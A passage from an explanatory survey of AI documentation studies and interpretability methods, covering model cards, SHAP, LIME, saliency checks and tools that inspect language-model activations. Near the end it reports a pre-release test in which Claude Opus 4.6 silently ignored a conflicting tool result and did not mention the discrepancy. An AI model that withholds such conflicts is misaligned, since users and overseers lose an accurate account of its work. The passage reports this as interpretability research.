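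The add-on did not help people find mistakes. Those using it corrected nine of the 24 contradictions they faced, and those without it corrected ten. Prompts can therefore get authors to fill in neglected sections without making the rest of the card more accurate. Bhat and colleagues also caution that they had just reminded both groups about model cards, which makes a laboratory a poor place to study such prompts. Researchers have since turned to software that writes the cards, as in *MetaGAI* (2026) and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). People would then have to find mistakes in text they did not write, and the participants in Bhat and colleagues' test missed most of the mistakes.

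### Buyers, clinicians and patients

Buyers often can't inspect the model, so they depend on these documents more than engineers do. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments sent to vendors of AI systems. They interviewed ten public employees and nine people from vendors, and analyzed 39 completed forms. Governments often wanted evidence for a purchasing decision, while vendors tended to treat the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and oversight that a buyer would need.

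The forms were more useful for starting a conversation between governments and vendors. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checks that vendors have completed it, and each government must interpret the answers alone. Kuehnert and colleagues judged the completed forms as technical experts, partly because purchasing staff may lack the knowledge to judge them. Their study is good evidence that the forms contain too little information, but it did not test how well a typical city buyer understands them.

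Much of the work on documentation for clinicians consists of proposals. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, designed a one-page "Model Facts" label on when and how to use a model's output and when to ignore it. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a tool for estimating the risk that a cancer will return, which people also used to guide the choice of initial treatment, though it was not meant for that. A clear label could warn doctors against such misuse, but only if they see it. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study, notes that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the time, training and information from manufacturers to check products themselves.

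In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, most patients found prototype labels for an AI cardiology device easy to read. Information about oversight by a health professional, regulatory approval, high performance and added value did the most to increase their trust and their willingness to use the device. Whether the developer had validated the device on outside data mattered less to them, although a test on outside data showed how many cases the widely used sepsis model missed. Patients can therefore find a label clear and persuasive but give too little weight to outside validation, one of the most important facts on it.

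### Did anyone decide better?

The largest of these experiments came closest to testing decisions. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public who reflected the US population by age, sex and race. Participants wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a full report on its risks and benefits or a short card on the same subject. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. These results don't show whether the card led to better decisions, because a clear, well-argued email can still recommend the wrong one.

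The table sorts the evidence by outcome.

| Outcome | Most relevant evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the document | Ten of 11 engineers opened a datasheet (Boyd) | Whether they would do so at work, with no researcher watching |
| Understanding it | Almost half of the analysts misunderstood a standard card (Crisan and colleagues); data users struggled to combine error figures (Triedman and colleagues) | How much a clearer document would help people who had not already seen another version |
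| Deciding differently | All four engineers who proposed replacing the dataset had a datasheet (Boyd); label content changed patients' stated willingness to use a device (*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*) | Whether people would act on these intentions |
| Deciding better | Indirect evidence only, from the quality of emails (Bogucka and colleagues) | Whether the recommendations were right |

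To test whether the documents help people make better decisions, researchers need a case with a known right answer. They could ask rural hospital committees to choose between two sepsis tools, one of which performs badly on rural patients. Half the committees would get model cards with separate results for rural patients, and the rest would get ordinary sales material. The researchers would then count how many committees in each group chose the better tool. None of the studies in the table ran a test like this.

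Most participants in experiments on how people read datasheets and model cards work with data or software. None of the experiments tested how regulators, auditors, teachers or people refused a loan use these documents. Bogucka and colleagues cite research by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that regulators and civil society organizations have had few opportunities to evaluate such documents, and that the technical details often didn't match the decisions these groups have to make.

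### Shorter, interactive or made for one audience

Short summaries have the best support, mainly from the experiment with 235 people. It compared a card with a full report, so it doesn't show that readers can do without the report. Bogucka and colleagues also describe a test in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand than a short one. The short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI, which is a drawback only if the AI deserved more trust. A summary with the details underneath would suit both readers who want a short version and those who want the details, and it would help more with a 28,000-word system card than with most documents. Wording also matters, because people who are less comfortable with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%".

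The evidence for interactive cards is weaker because it comes mostly from what 20 people said they preferred. The cards' main attraction is that readers can try the model instead of relying on the developer's description, but a few trials can mislead. One expert who reviewed the early designs thought the model did well on a particular group until they noticed how few examples the score was based on. Crisan and colleagues see interactive cards as a first step toward a proper analysis. Someone also has to maintain the software for as long as people use the card.

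The main argument for giving each audience a separate document is that different audiences want to know different things. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians were more interested in overall performance and regulatory approval than in technical details, while regulators emphasized being able to understand how a model works. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* argues that existing formats often overlook the technology's end users and that patients need their own label. But separate documents take more work to maintain. A company that corrects a test score has to correct it in every version, and if it overlooks the patient label, that label could stay wrong for years.

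Asking each audience what it wants can also lead developers to omit facts it needs. A developer who built a patient label around the facts that most increase trust would put regulatory approval at the top and might leave out whether anyone had tested the device on outside data. A safer label would start from the decision the patient faces and include the facts that should change it, even if few patients ask for them.

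## What do packages that score a model's inputs compute?

Readers of a model card depend on what the developer chose to write. Someone who can run the model can also use an interpretability package to calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Researchers call this feature attribution. In a glassbox model, the contributions are parts of the model itself, so the package only has to display them. For any other model, the package calculates the contributions afterwards by running the model on chosen inputs and analyzing the results. These post-hoc explanations are available for far more models, but they depend on settings the user may never have looked at.

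### Models that people can read directly

The main glassbox model in InterpretML is the Explainable Boosting Machine. It is an additive model, which means that it has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves. Nori and colleagues give the formula

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the predicted outcome, such as the probability of sepsis. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and each f is the curve for one feature. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which these terms can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds.

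Suppose a sepsis model starts at −3 on this scale, a probability of about 5%. A heart rate of 120 adds 1.2, an age of 70 adds 0.5 and a normal temperature subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.5, or about 18%. If the model has only these three features, the four numbers are a complete explanation of the prediction, because the model adds them to produce it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact for this reason.

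To read a curve, a user finds the patient's value along the bottom and reads off the height, which is the amount the model adds or subtracts. In an example from Nori and colleagues, the curve for age climbs between 20 and 50, so the model gives older people in that range a higher probability, all else being equal. A flat stretch means that differences in that range don't affect the prediction. The effect of a given height depends on the starting probability, so heights can't be read as percentage points. Adding 1.2 raises a probability of 5% to about 15%, but one of 50% to about 77%.

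Separate curves cannot represent effects that depend on two features together, such as a drug that is dangerous only for people with kidney disease. The Explainable Boosting Machine can therefore add terms for pairs of features. These terms usually make it more accurate but also harder to read. Shree Charran (2023) warns in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that the model may include spurious pairs involving redundant features, and that one feature may dominate all the pairs.

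Overlapping features also complicate the curves. If the data include two measures of blood pressure, a model can split their joint effect between the two curves in many ways and make almost the same predictions. The training procedure reduces this problem by cycling through all the features, one at a time, in very small steps.

A readable model can compete with other models on tables of data, though many people expect it to be less accurate. Nori and colleagues, who made the package, compared their Explainable Boosting Machine with four other models on five datasets, all at default settings. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On heart disease records from 303 patients, the Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.916 and XGBoost, a popular model that combines many decision trees, scored 0.870. On 284,807 records in a credit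 fraud dataset, XGBoost was slightly ahead, at 0.981 to 0.975. The default settings clearly didn't suit every model, since one tree-based model scored only 0.685 on the fraud data, where plain logistic regression scored 0.979. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which model would win after careful tuning.

### LIME's local approximation

A hospital that buys a sepsis tool usually gets whatever model the vendor chose. If people can't read that model directly, they can use LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. It works in five steps:

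1. Make many altered versions of the patient's record.
2. Run the original model on each version.
3. Give more weight to the versions closest to the real record.
4. Fit a linear model, with only a few features, to the original model's predictions.
5. Report that linear model's coefficients as the features' scores.

The result depends on how far the altered records are from the real one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for heart rates up to 90. The predicted risk then rises in a straight line to 50% at a heart rate of 110 and stays at 50% for higher rates. The patient's heart rate is 120. If LIME uses only heart rates between 115 and 125, every prediction is 50% and heart rate gets a score of zero. If it uses rates between 80 and 160, heart rate gets a clearly positive score. Both of the linear models that LIME fits are reasonable summaries of the original model over their own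 range.

The records are also altered at random, so two runs can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined such sources of uncertainty in LIME and concluded that users should not overlook them. Using more records makes the scores steadier but doesn't determine how wide the range should be.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP starts from a comparison instead of a neighborhood. Its makers, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. They do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is

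φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. There are n features in total, and |S| of them are in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is known too.

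The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes at each step, and averaging each feature's changes over all possible orders. Suppose a lender's model predicts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan early. The prediction is 0.3 with no features known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.4 with education alone and 0.7 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from education |
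|---|---|---|
| Income, then education | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Education, then income | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The scores add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Income alone adds 0.2 and education alone adds 0.1. Averaging over the orders splits the remaining 0.1, which the features add only in combination, equally between them.

The case for this formula is that it is the only way of sharing the total that satisfies three conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists them. Two features that always make the same difference get the same score. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two. The proof takes the values of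 v as given, but someone has to decide how to calculate them.

For a linear model, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives each feature's SHAP score as the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the prediction, an applicant who earns $5,000 more than average gets a score of 0.05 for income. An applicant with average income gets zero, even though the model gives income the same weight for both applicants, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

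Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for most models, because the number of sets doubles with each extra feature and passes a billion at 30 features. So the software estimates the scores from a sample of sets, or uses faster methods for particular kinds of models, such as decision trees.

### A copy that changes the ranking

Suppose the lender's data also include an exact copy of the income column. If the software infers missing features from known ones, it can recover either income column from the other. With one or both income columns, the prediction is therefore 0.5 without education and 0.7 with it.

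Three features have six possible orders. Education comes first in two of them, where it adds 0.1. In the other four, it comes after at least one income column, so it adds 0.2. Its average is about 0.167. The two income columns each get half of the rest, about 0.117.

Education now ranks first, although the copy gave the model no new information and the prediction is still 0.7. The two income columns together get only 0.233, so adding their scores doesn't recover the original 0.25 either. Kumar and colleagues, who derived this effect in general form, point out that two auditors could get different scores for a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, because only one of them counted a perfectly matching column as a separate feature.

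### Filling in absent features

Most models can't run on a record with blanks, so the software has to fill them in. It can use values typical of people who share the known features, as in the example above. It can also ignore the known features and use values from other people in the data or from one fixed reference case. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), inferring the missing values from the known features and drawing them independently of those features are certain to give the same scores only when the features are statistically independent of one another, which they rarely are.

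With independent filling, the effect of the copied column depends on how the model uses it. The table assumes that income and education alone give the same four predictions as before. In the last row, the model averages the two income columns, and its output is linear in that average.

| Data, model and filling | Income | Copy of income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.25 | – | 0.15 |
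| Copy added, absent features inferred from known ones | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.167 |
| Copy added but unused by the model, independent filling | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Model averages both columns, independent filling | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

Independent filling gives the unused copy a score of zero, which is what an engineer checking the model's inputs would want. In the last row, education still ranks first, but the scores of the two income columns add up to the original 0.25.

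However, independent filling creates applicants who could not exist. It may give one applicant an income of $40,000 and a copied income of $90,000 taken from somebody else. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that is always the product of two others. Filling it independently almost always breaks that rule, producing a case unlike any in the model's training data. The model's predictions for such cases may be arbitrary, yet they affect the explanation of an ordinary applicant.

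Inferring the absent features avoids impossible records but can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still got scores because they were related to those three. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a score that a lender's model uses ethnicity.

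This approach also works badly when data are sparse. If nobody else in the data has an applicant's exact income, age or debt, any one of these facts identifies the applicant, so whichever comes first is assigned the entire effect. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi reduce the problem by treating similar values as equal, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

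*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither way of filling in absent values is right in general. Filling them in independently suits someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses, while someone who wants to know what a fact about a person reveals about the likely prediction has reason to infer them. Users can't always tell from a method's description which approach it takes. Kumar and colleagues found that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by inferring absent features, but that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, assumes that features are independent when it estimates the scores. A chart of SHAP scores is therefore hard to interpret unless its author reports the version, how absent values were filled in, and the comparison group.

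### Neural networks and the sanity checks

Captum, which Meta developed for models built with the PyTorch software, specializes in neural networks. Many of its methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, for example, changes a reference input, such as a black image, into the real one in small steps and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. Besides scores, AI Explainability 360, which IBM started, offers explanations such as simple rules, typical examples from the data, and small changes that would have led to a different result.

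For images, software often displays the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the highest-scoring pixels. A map might convincingly outline the bird in a photograph even if the model had learned nothing about birds. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

One test replaced a network's learned settings with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. The other test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Since the labels were meaningless, this network could only guess on new images, and its maps should have differed from those of a properly trained network.

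Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of the network's later layers, changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the network's settings were random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model.

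After the network's settings were randomized, Integrated Gradients produced a different pattern of positive and negative scores, but the bird was still visible, so a person looking at the map could easily miss that the explanation had changed. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the reference. If the reference is black, black pixels always score zero and the shape of the object remains, whatever the network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

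*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-settings test to a newer kind of image model and found that its maps changed considerably, as they should. But the original experiments covered only image classifiers and did not include LIME or SHAP. An explanation that fails the test by staying the same is useless for finding the model's faults, but one that passes could still be wrong about the model.

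### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several methods on the same prediction, partly hoping the results will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists worried most when methods named different top features, gave a feature opposite signs or ranked the features differently. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

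Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of images. One table had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods appeared to agree more on the top five features, but any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three. They generally disagreed more on the news articles, where every word is a feature.

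For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of an image, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the heart-rate example, for the patient whose heart rate is 120, LIME with a narrow range gives heart rate a score of zero. SHAP, using a reference patient with a heart rate of 85, gives it a score of 40 percentage points. LIME's score reflects the fact that a slightly slower heart rate would leave the prediction unchanged. SHAP's score reflects the fact that heart rate is the entire reason this patient's risk is higher than the reference patient's. The user has to decide which of these facts matters.

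Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP most often. A well-known name is a poor reason to prefer a score, since two versions of SHAP can disagree.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in absent features and how they handle effects that depend on several features together. It then looks for groups of cases within which the methods agree. This could help a lender see, for instance, that explanations are consistent for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones. Agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model, because methods that share an assumption can make the same error.

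### What no score of this kind can guarantee

People often use a feature's score to predict what would happen if that feature changed. An applicant whose income scored +0.2 might assume that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many kinds of models this inference can be no more reliable than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

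These properties cause trouble even in a model with one feature. Suppose a sepsis model uses only heart rate and predicts a 50% risk for one patient, compared with 20% on average. A complete method must give heart rate a score of 30 points, whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay level if the patient's heart slowed a little. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem remains with more features. For any score a feature could get and any behavior on inputs close to the patient's, some possible model has both.

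A perfect test for distinguishing two kinds of local behavior, such as a prediction that rises with a feature and one that falls, would identify 100% of each kind. If the test relies only on scores from a complete and linear method, the percentages it can guarantee for the two kinds add up to at most 100, which flipping a coin also achieves, with 50% for each.

The theorem applies only if the feature can vary around the person's value and the comparison group includes cases outside the range of interest. The possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the person and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually are, but the theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which are not. The theorem also describes the worst case, so a user who knows more about the model, for example that its prediction never falls as income rises, can draw conclusions that the score alone would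 not support.

SHAP might work better on models trained on real data than the theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested it and other methods on neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. All the tests concerned changes near the original input, so they don't show that SHAP fails at what it is designed to do, which is to divide the difference between an output and the average output among the features.

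Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change to an input would do by making the change and running the model again. For example, a user can run an applicant's record through the model with an income $5,000 higher, then $10,000 higher, and so on. Testing many features at once takes more runs. In one of their examples, they needed about 20,000 to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model was sensitive to any of ten features, assuming a limit on how fast its output could change. That takes little computation for a small model, but the user needs unrestricted access to it.

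Günther, Szabados and colleagues find in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026) that whether an explanation is informative depends largely on how complex the model may be. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone does not. SHAP scores fail this modest test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can treat one person specially without changing its predictions for any given sample of other people. If the trees have a known maximum depth, SHAP scores become informative. A vendor could therefore make its explanations more useful by also disclosing limits on the model's complexity.

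The same paper shows that SHAP scores are uninformative for additive models too if the curves may have any number of steps, because each score gives the height of a curve at only one point. InterpretML users can avoid this problem by looking at the whole curve. Being able to see the whole curve is a stronger reason to use a glassbox model than getting exact scores for one person.

### Same data, different model

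All of these results are about explaining one fixed model. Developers also retrain their models, and a lender may choose among several that are equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is about ranking features over a whole dataset when some of them are closely correlated.

Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information, and two training runs produce equally good models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. A ranking faithful to each model must put income first for one and savings first for the other, so it changes with retraining. A ranking that never changes is wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two features, in which case it no longer ranks every feature. Caraker and colleagues proved this in general form and checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets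 and found unstable rankings in 68%.

One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP scores, and report two features as tied when the data can't show which matters more. This helps a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less useful to a refused applicant, who needs an explanation of the one model that made the decision.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared different types of models across 24 datasets, only on cases where they gave the same yes-or-no answer. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between their SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed on the rankings, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. Giving the same answer is a loose standard, since one model might put an applicant's chance of repaying at 51% and another at 95%. Even so,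 a lender can't justify one model's explanation by pointing out that a different model reached the same decision.

### What a score entitles someone to say

Readers need to know the comparison group and how absent values were filled in to understand what a SHAP score measures. With those details, a report can say, "Compared with last year's patients, and with absent values drawn independently, this patient's heart rate added 0.12 to the model's output." Sarpong and Commey argue that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

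These explanations describe the model's output, but people often want to draw conclusions about causes. If a recent antibiotic order raised a patient's sepsis score, canceling the order would lower the score but could kill the patient. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that common methods ignore the fact that changing one feature in the real world may change another, as a pay raise can reduce a person's debts. The paper's alternative includes such indirect effects, but users have to supply at least a partial account of what causes what, because the software can't work that out from the model.

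Scores are also weak evidence of fairness. Ethnicity can score zero in a lender's model that still disadvantages an ethnic group through postal codes, and a nonzero score may only reflect how the software filled in absent features. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group, an auditor needs outcomes for that group, such as the separate results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted on model cards. The source of the explanation also matters. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that owners can build models whose explanations look harmless.

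Scores also cannot establish that a model is safe. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of every alarm a sepsis model raised would leave out the patients it missed.

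## What do toolkits that look inside language models show?

SHAP and LIME explain a single number, such as a sepsis score. They are much less useful for understanding a language model that drafts a hospital's discharge notes. The model writes a 300-word note by making several hundred predictions, each based on the patient's record and everything it has written so far. If the record has 5,000 words, scoring every input for every word of the note would give more than 1.5 million numbers. Those numbers would still leave some of the most important questions unanswered, such as why the model left out a penicillin allergy, because the note would contain no word to score.

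A model can also work out things that are not in the text it receives. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit", and the team found signs of that word in its internal activity before it began the line. Scoring the words of the first line could not reveal this, because "rabbit" is not among those words.

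Researchers study such intermediate steps through a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. To record activations, someone has to run the model's *weights*, the settings it learned in training.

### Reading and changing activations

TransformerLens and nnsight are Python packages for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs. With nnsight, a user can set the output of the first layer to zero in one line of code and see how the answer changes. nnsight works with any PyTorch model, and its version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. People who can't run a large model themselves can send the same code to NDIF, a shared research service that hosts models.

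TransformerLens used to work on its own rewritten copies of models. Larson (2026), the package's main maintainer, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding each new model design took a lot of work and that any difference between the copy and the original could cause bugs. Since April 2026 the package has instead wrapped the original model in a common interface, so users study the same model that everyone else runs. It supports 48 designs and 9,000 models. Older versions adjusted a model's weights by default when loading it, but the new interface does so only on request.

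Both packages give users raw numbers. Google's Gemma Scope adds ready-made dictionaries of *internal features*, which are patterns of activity that people try to match with ideas such as "French text" or "insult". Google DeepMind's second edition, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. The researcher David Chanin has published dictionaries for the newer Gemma 4 models on Neuronpedia.

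Neuronpedia is an open-source website, partly funded by Anthropic, where people can search more than 50 million internal features and other patterns, and strengthen or weaken them to see how a model's writing changes. It often adds new methods. In July 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added the Jacobian Lens, another Anthropic tool for inspecting activations, and in August it released its own software for running such tools faster.

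### From activations to a labeled feature

A single number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so people can't interpret the numbers directly. The most common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

First, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation h for each token at one layer. Second, they train the sparse autoencoder to produce a close copy of each activation:

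ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is an internal feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and b is a fixed starting point. Most of the f values should be zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters.

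The choice of λ affects what researchers later find. Suppose one dictionary copies an activation with an error of 2, using 40 features with a total strength of 30. Another has an error of 8 but uses only ten features, with a total strength of 12. Each dictionary's score is its error plus λ times its total strength, and a lower score is better. If λ is 0.1, the first dictionary is better, with a score of 5 against 9.2. If λ is 0.5, the second is better, with 14 against 17. A researcher who chose 0.1 would therefore see 40 active features, while one who chose 0.5 would see ten in the same model.

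Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 by penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength. Users can choose dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features, in versions with about 10 to 20, 30 to 60, or 90 to 150 features active at a time. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active, for most people, which means that roughly one feature in 6,000 is active on any one token.

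In the third step, someone labels each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. If those passages are all recipes containing chocolate, the label might be "chocolate in recipes". Language models now write many of the labels. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025), the founder of Neuronpedia, describes an automatic method that also uses the next words a feature makes more likely. This helps label features that are mainly about what the model is going to write.

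The fourth step is to change the feature and observe the output. If strengthening the chocolate feature makes the model add chocolate to an omelette recipe, that is some causal evidence for the label. If the output doesn't change, the feature may be active in text about chocolate without affecting what the model writes.

| Step | Measurement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Record activations | The numbers themselves | None, apart from the choice of text and layer |
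| Train the autoencoder | The reconstruction error and how many features are active | Treating the dictionary entries as the model's own units |
| Label a feature | Which passages activate it most | The label, from a person or a language model |
| Change the feature | How the output changes | Whether that change fits the label |

A label can therefore be much less certain than the numbers beside it. *White-Box Interpretability*, notes on how Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature's activity is measured, but its label is someone's interpretation of the passages that activate it, so the word "guilt" does not establish that the model feels anything.

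### Graphs of how features influence an answer

The open package circuit-tracer estimates how a model got from one active feature to the next, which a list of features doesn't show. It uses *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate one of the model's processing steps instead of copying its activations. It produces an *attribution graph*, whose arrows show how much each input token and active feature directly contributed to later features and to the candidates for the next token. Users can then set a feature to another value and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

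In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculating tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model reached its reply. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's "ends in 92" did. The model had apparently worked out the answer early and then relied on that answer. Someone who read only the conversation could have guessed this but would have had no evidence for it.

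When Anthropic released the tools, it wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an error node, which can influence the answer but has no label. The software also drops some nodes to keep the graph small enough to read. By default, it keeps those that together account for 80% of the influence, according to circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

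Each graph also covers only the choice of a single next token, so the doctor who wants to know why the discharge note omits an allergy would have to decide which of several hundred tokens to examine. The original graphs also did not show why a model drew on one earlier token more than another. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a version from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that traces this.

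### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that replaces the dictionary with a pair of language models, which they call a natural language autoencoder. The first model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. They train both models to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

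The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of the information in it. The rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and they contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that was not in the passage. Claims were more often right when they were about general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighboring tokens. The team could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was "thinking", which people most want to know about.

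The team could test some descriptions by changing them. In the description from the end of the couplet's first line, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt the activation from each version and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. It is still good evidence that the activity affected the rhyme, because the prompt stayed the same.

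### What system cards report from inside the model

Anthropic uses these methods before releasing its models and has reported results in its system cards since at least April 2026, when it published a card for Mythos Preview with a section on the model's internals. The most convincing findings are those that someone could confirm in another way.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Developers can correct a fault like this, and the examples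 are evidence of it that doesn't depend on the descriptions.

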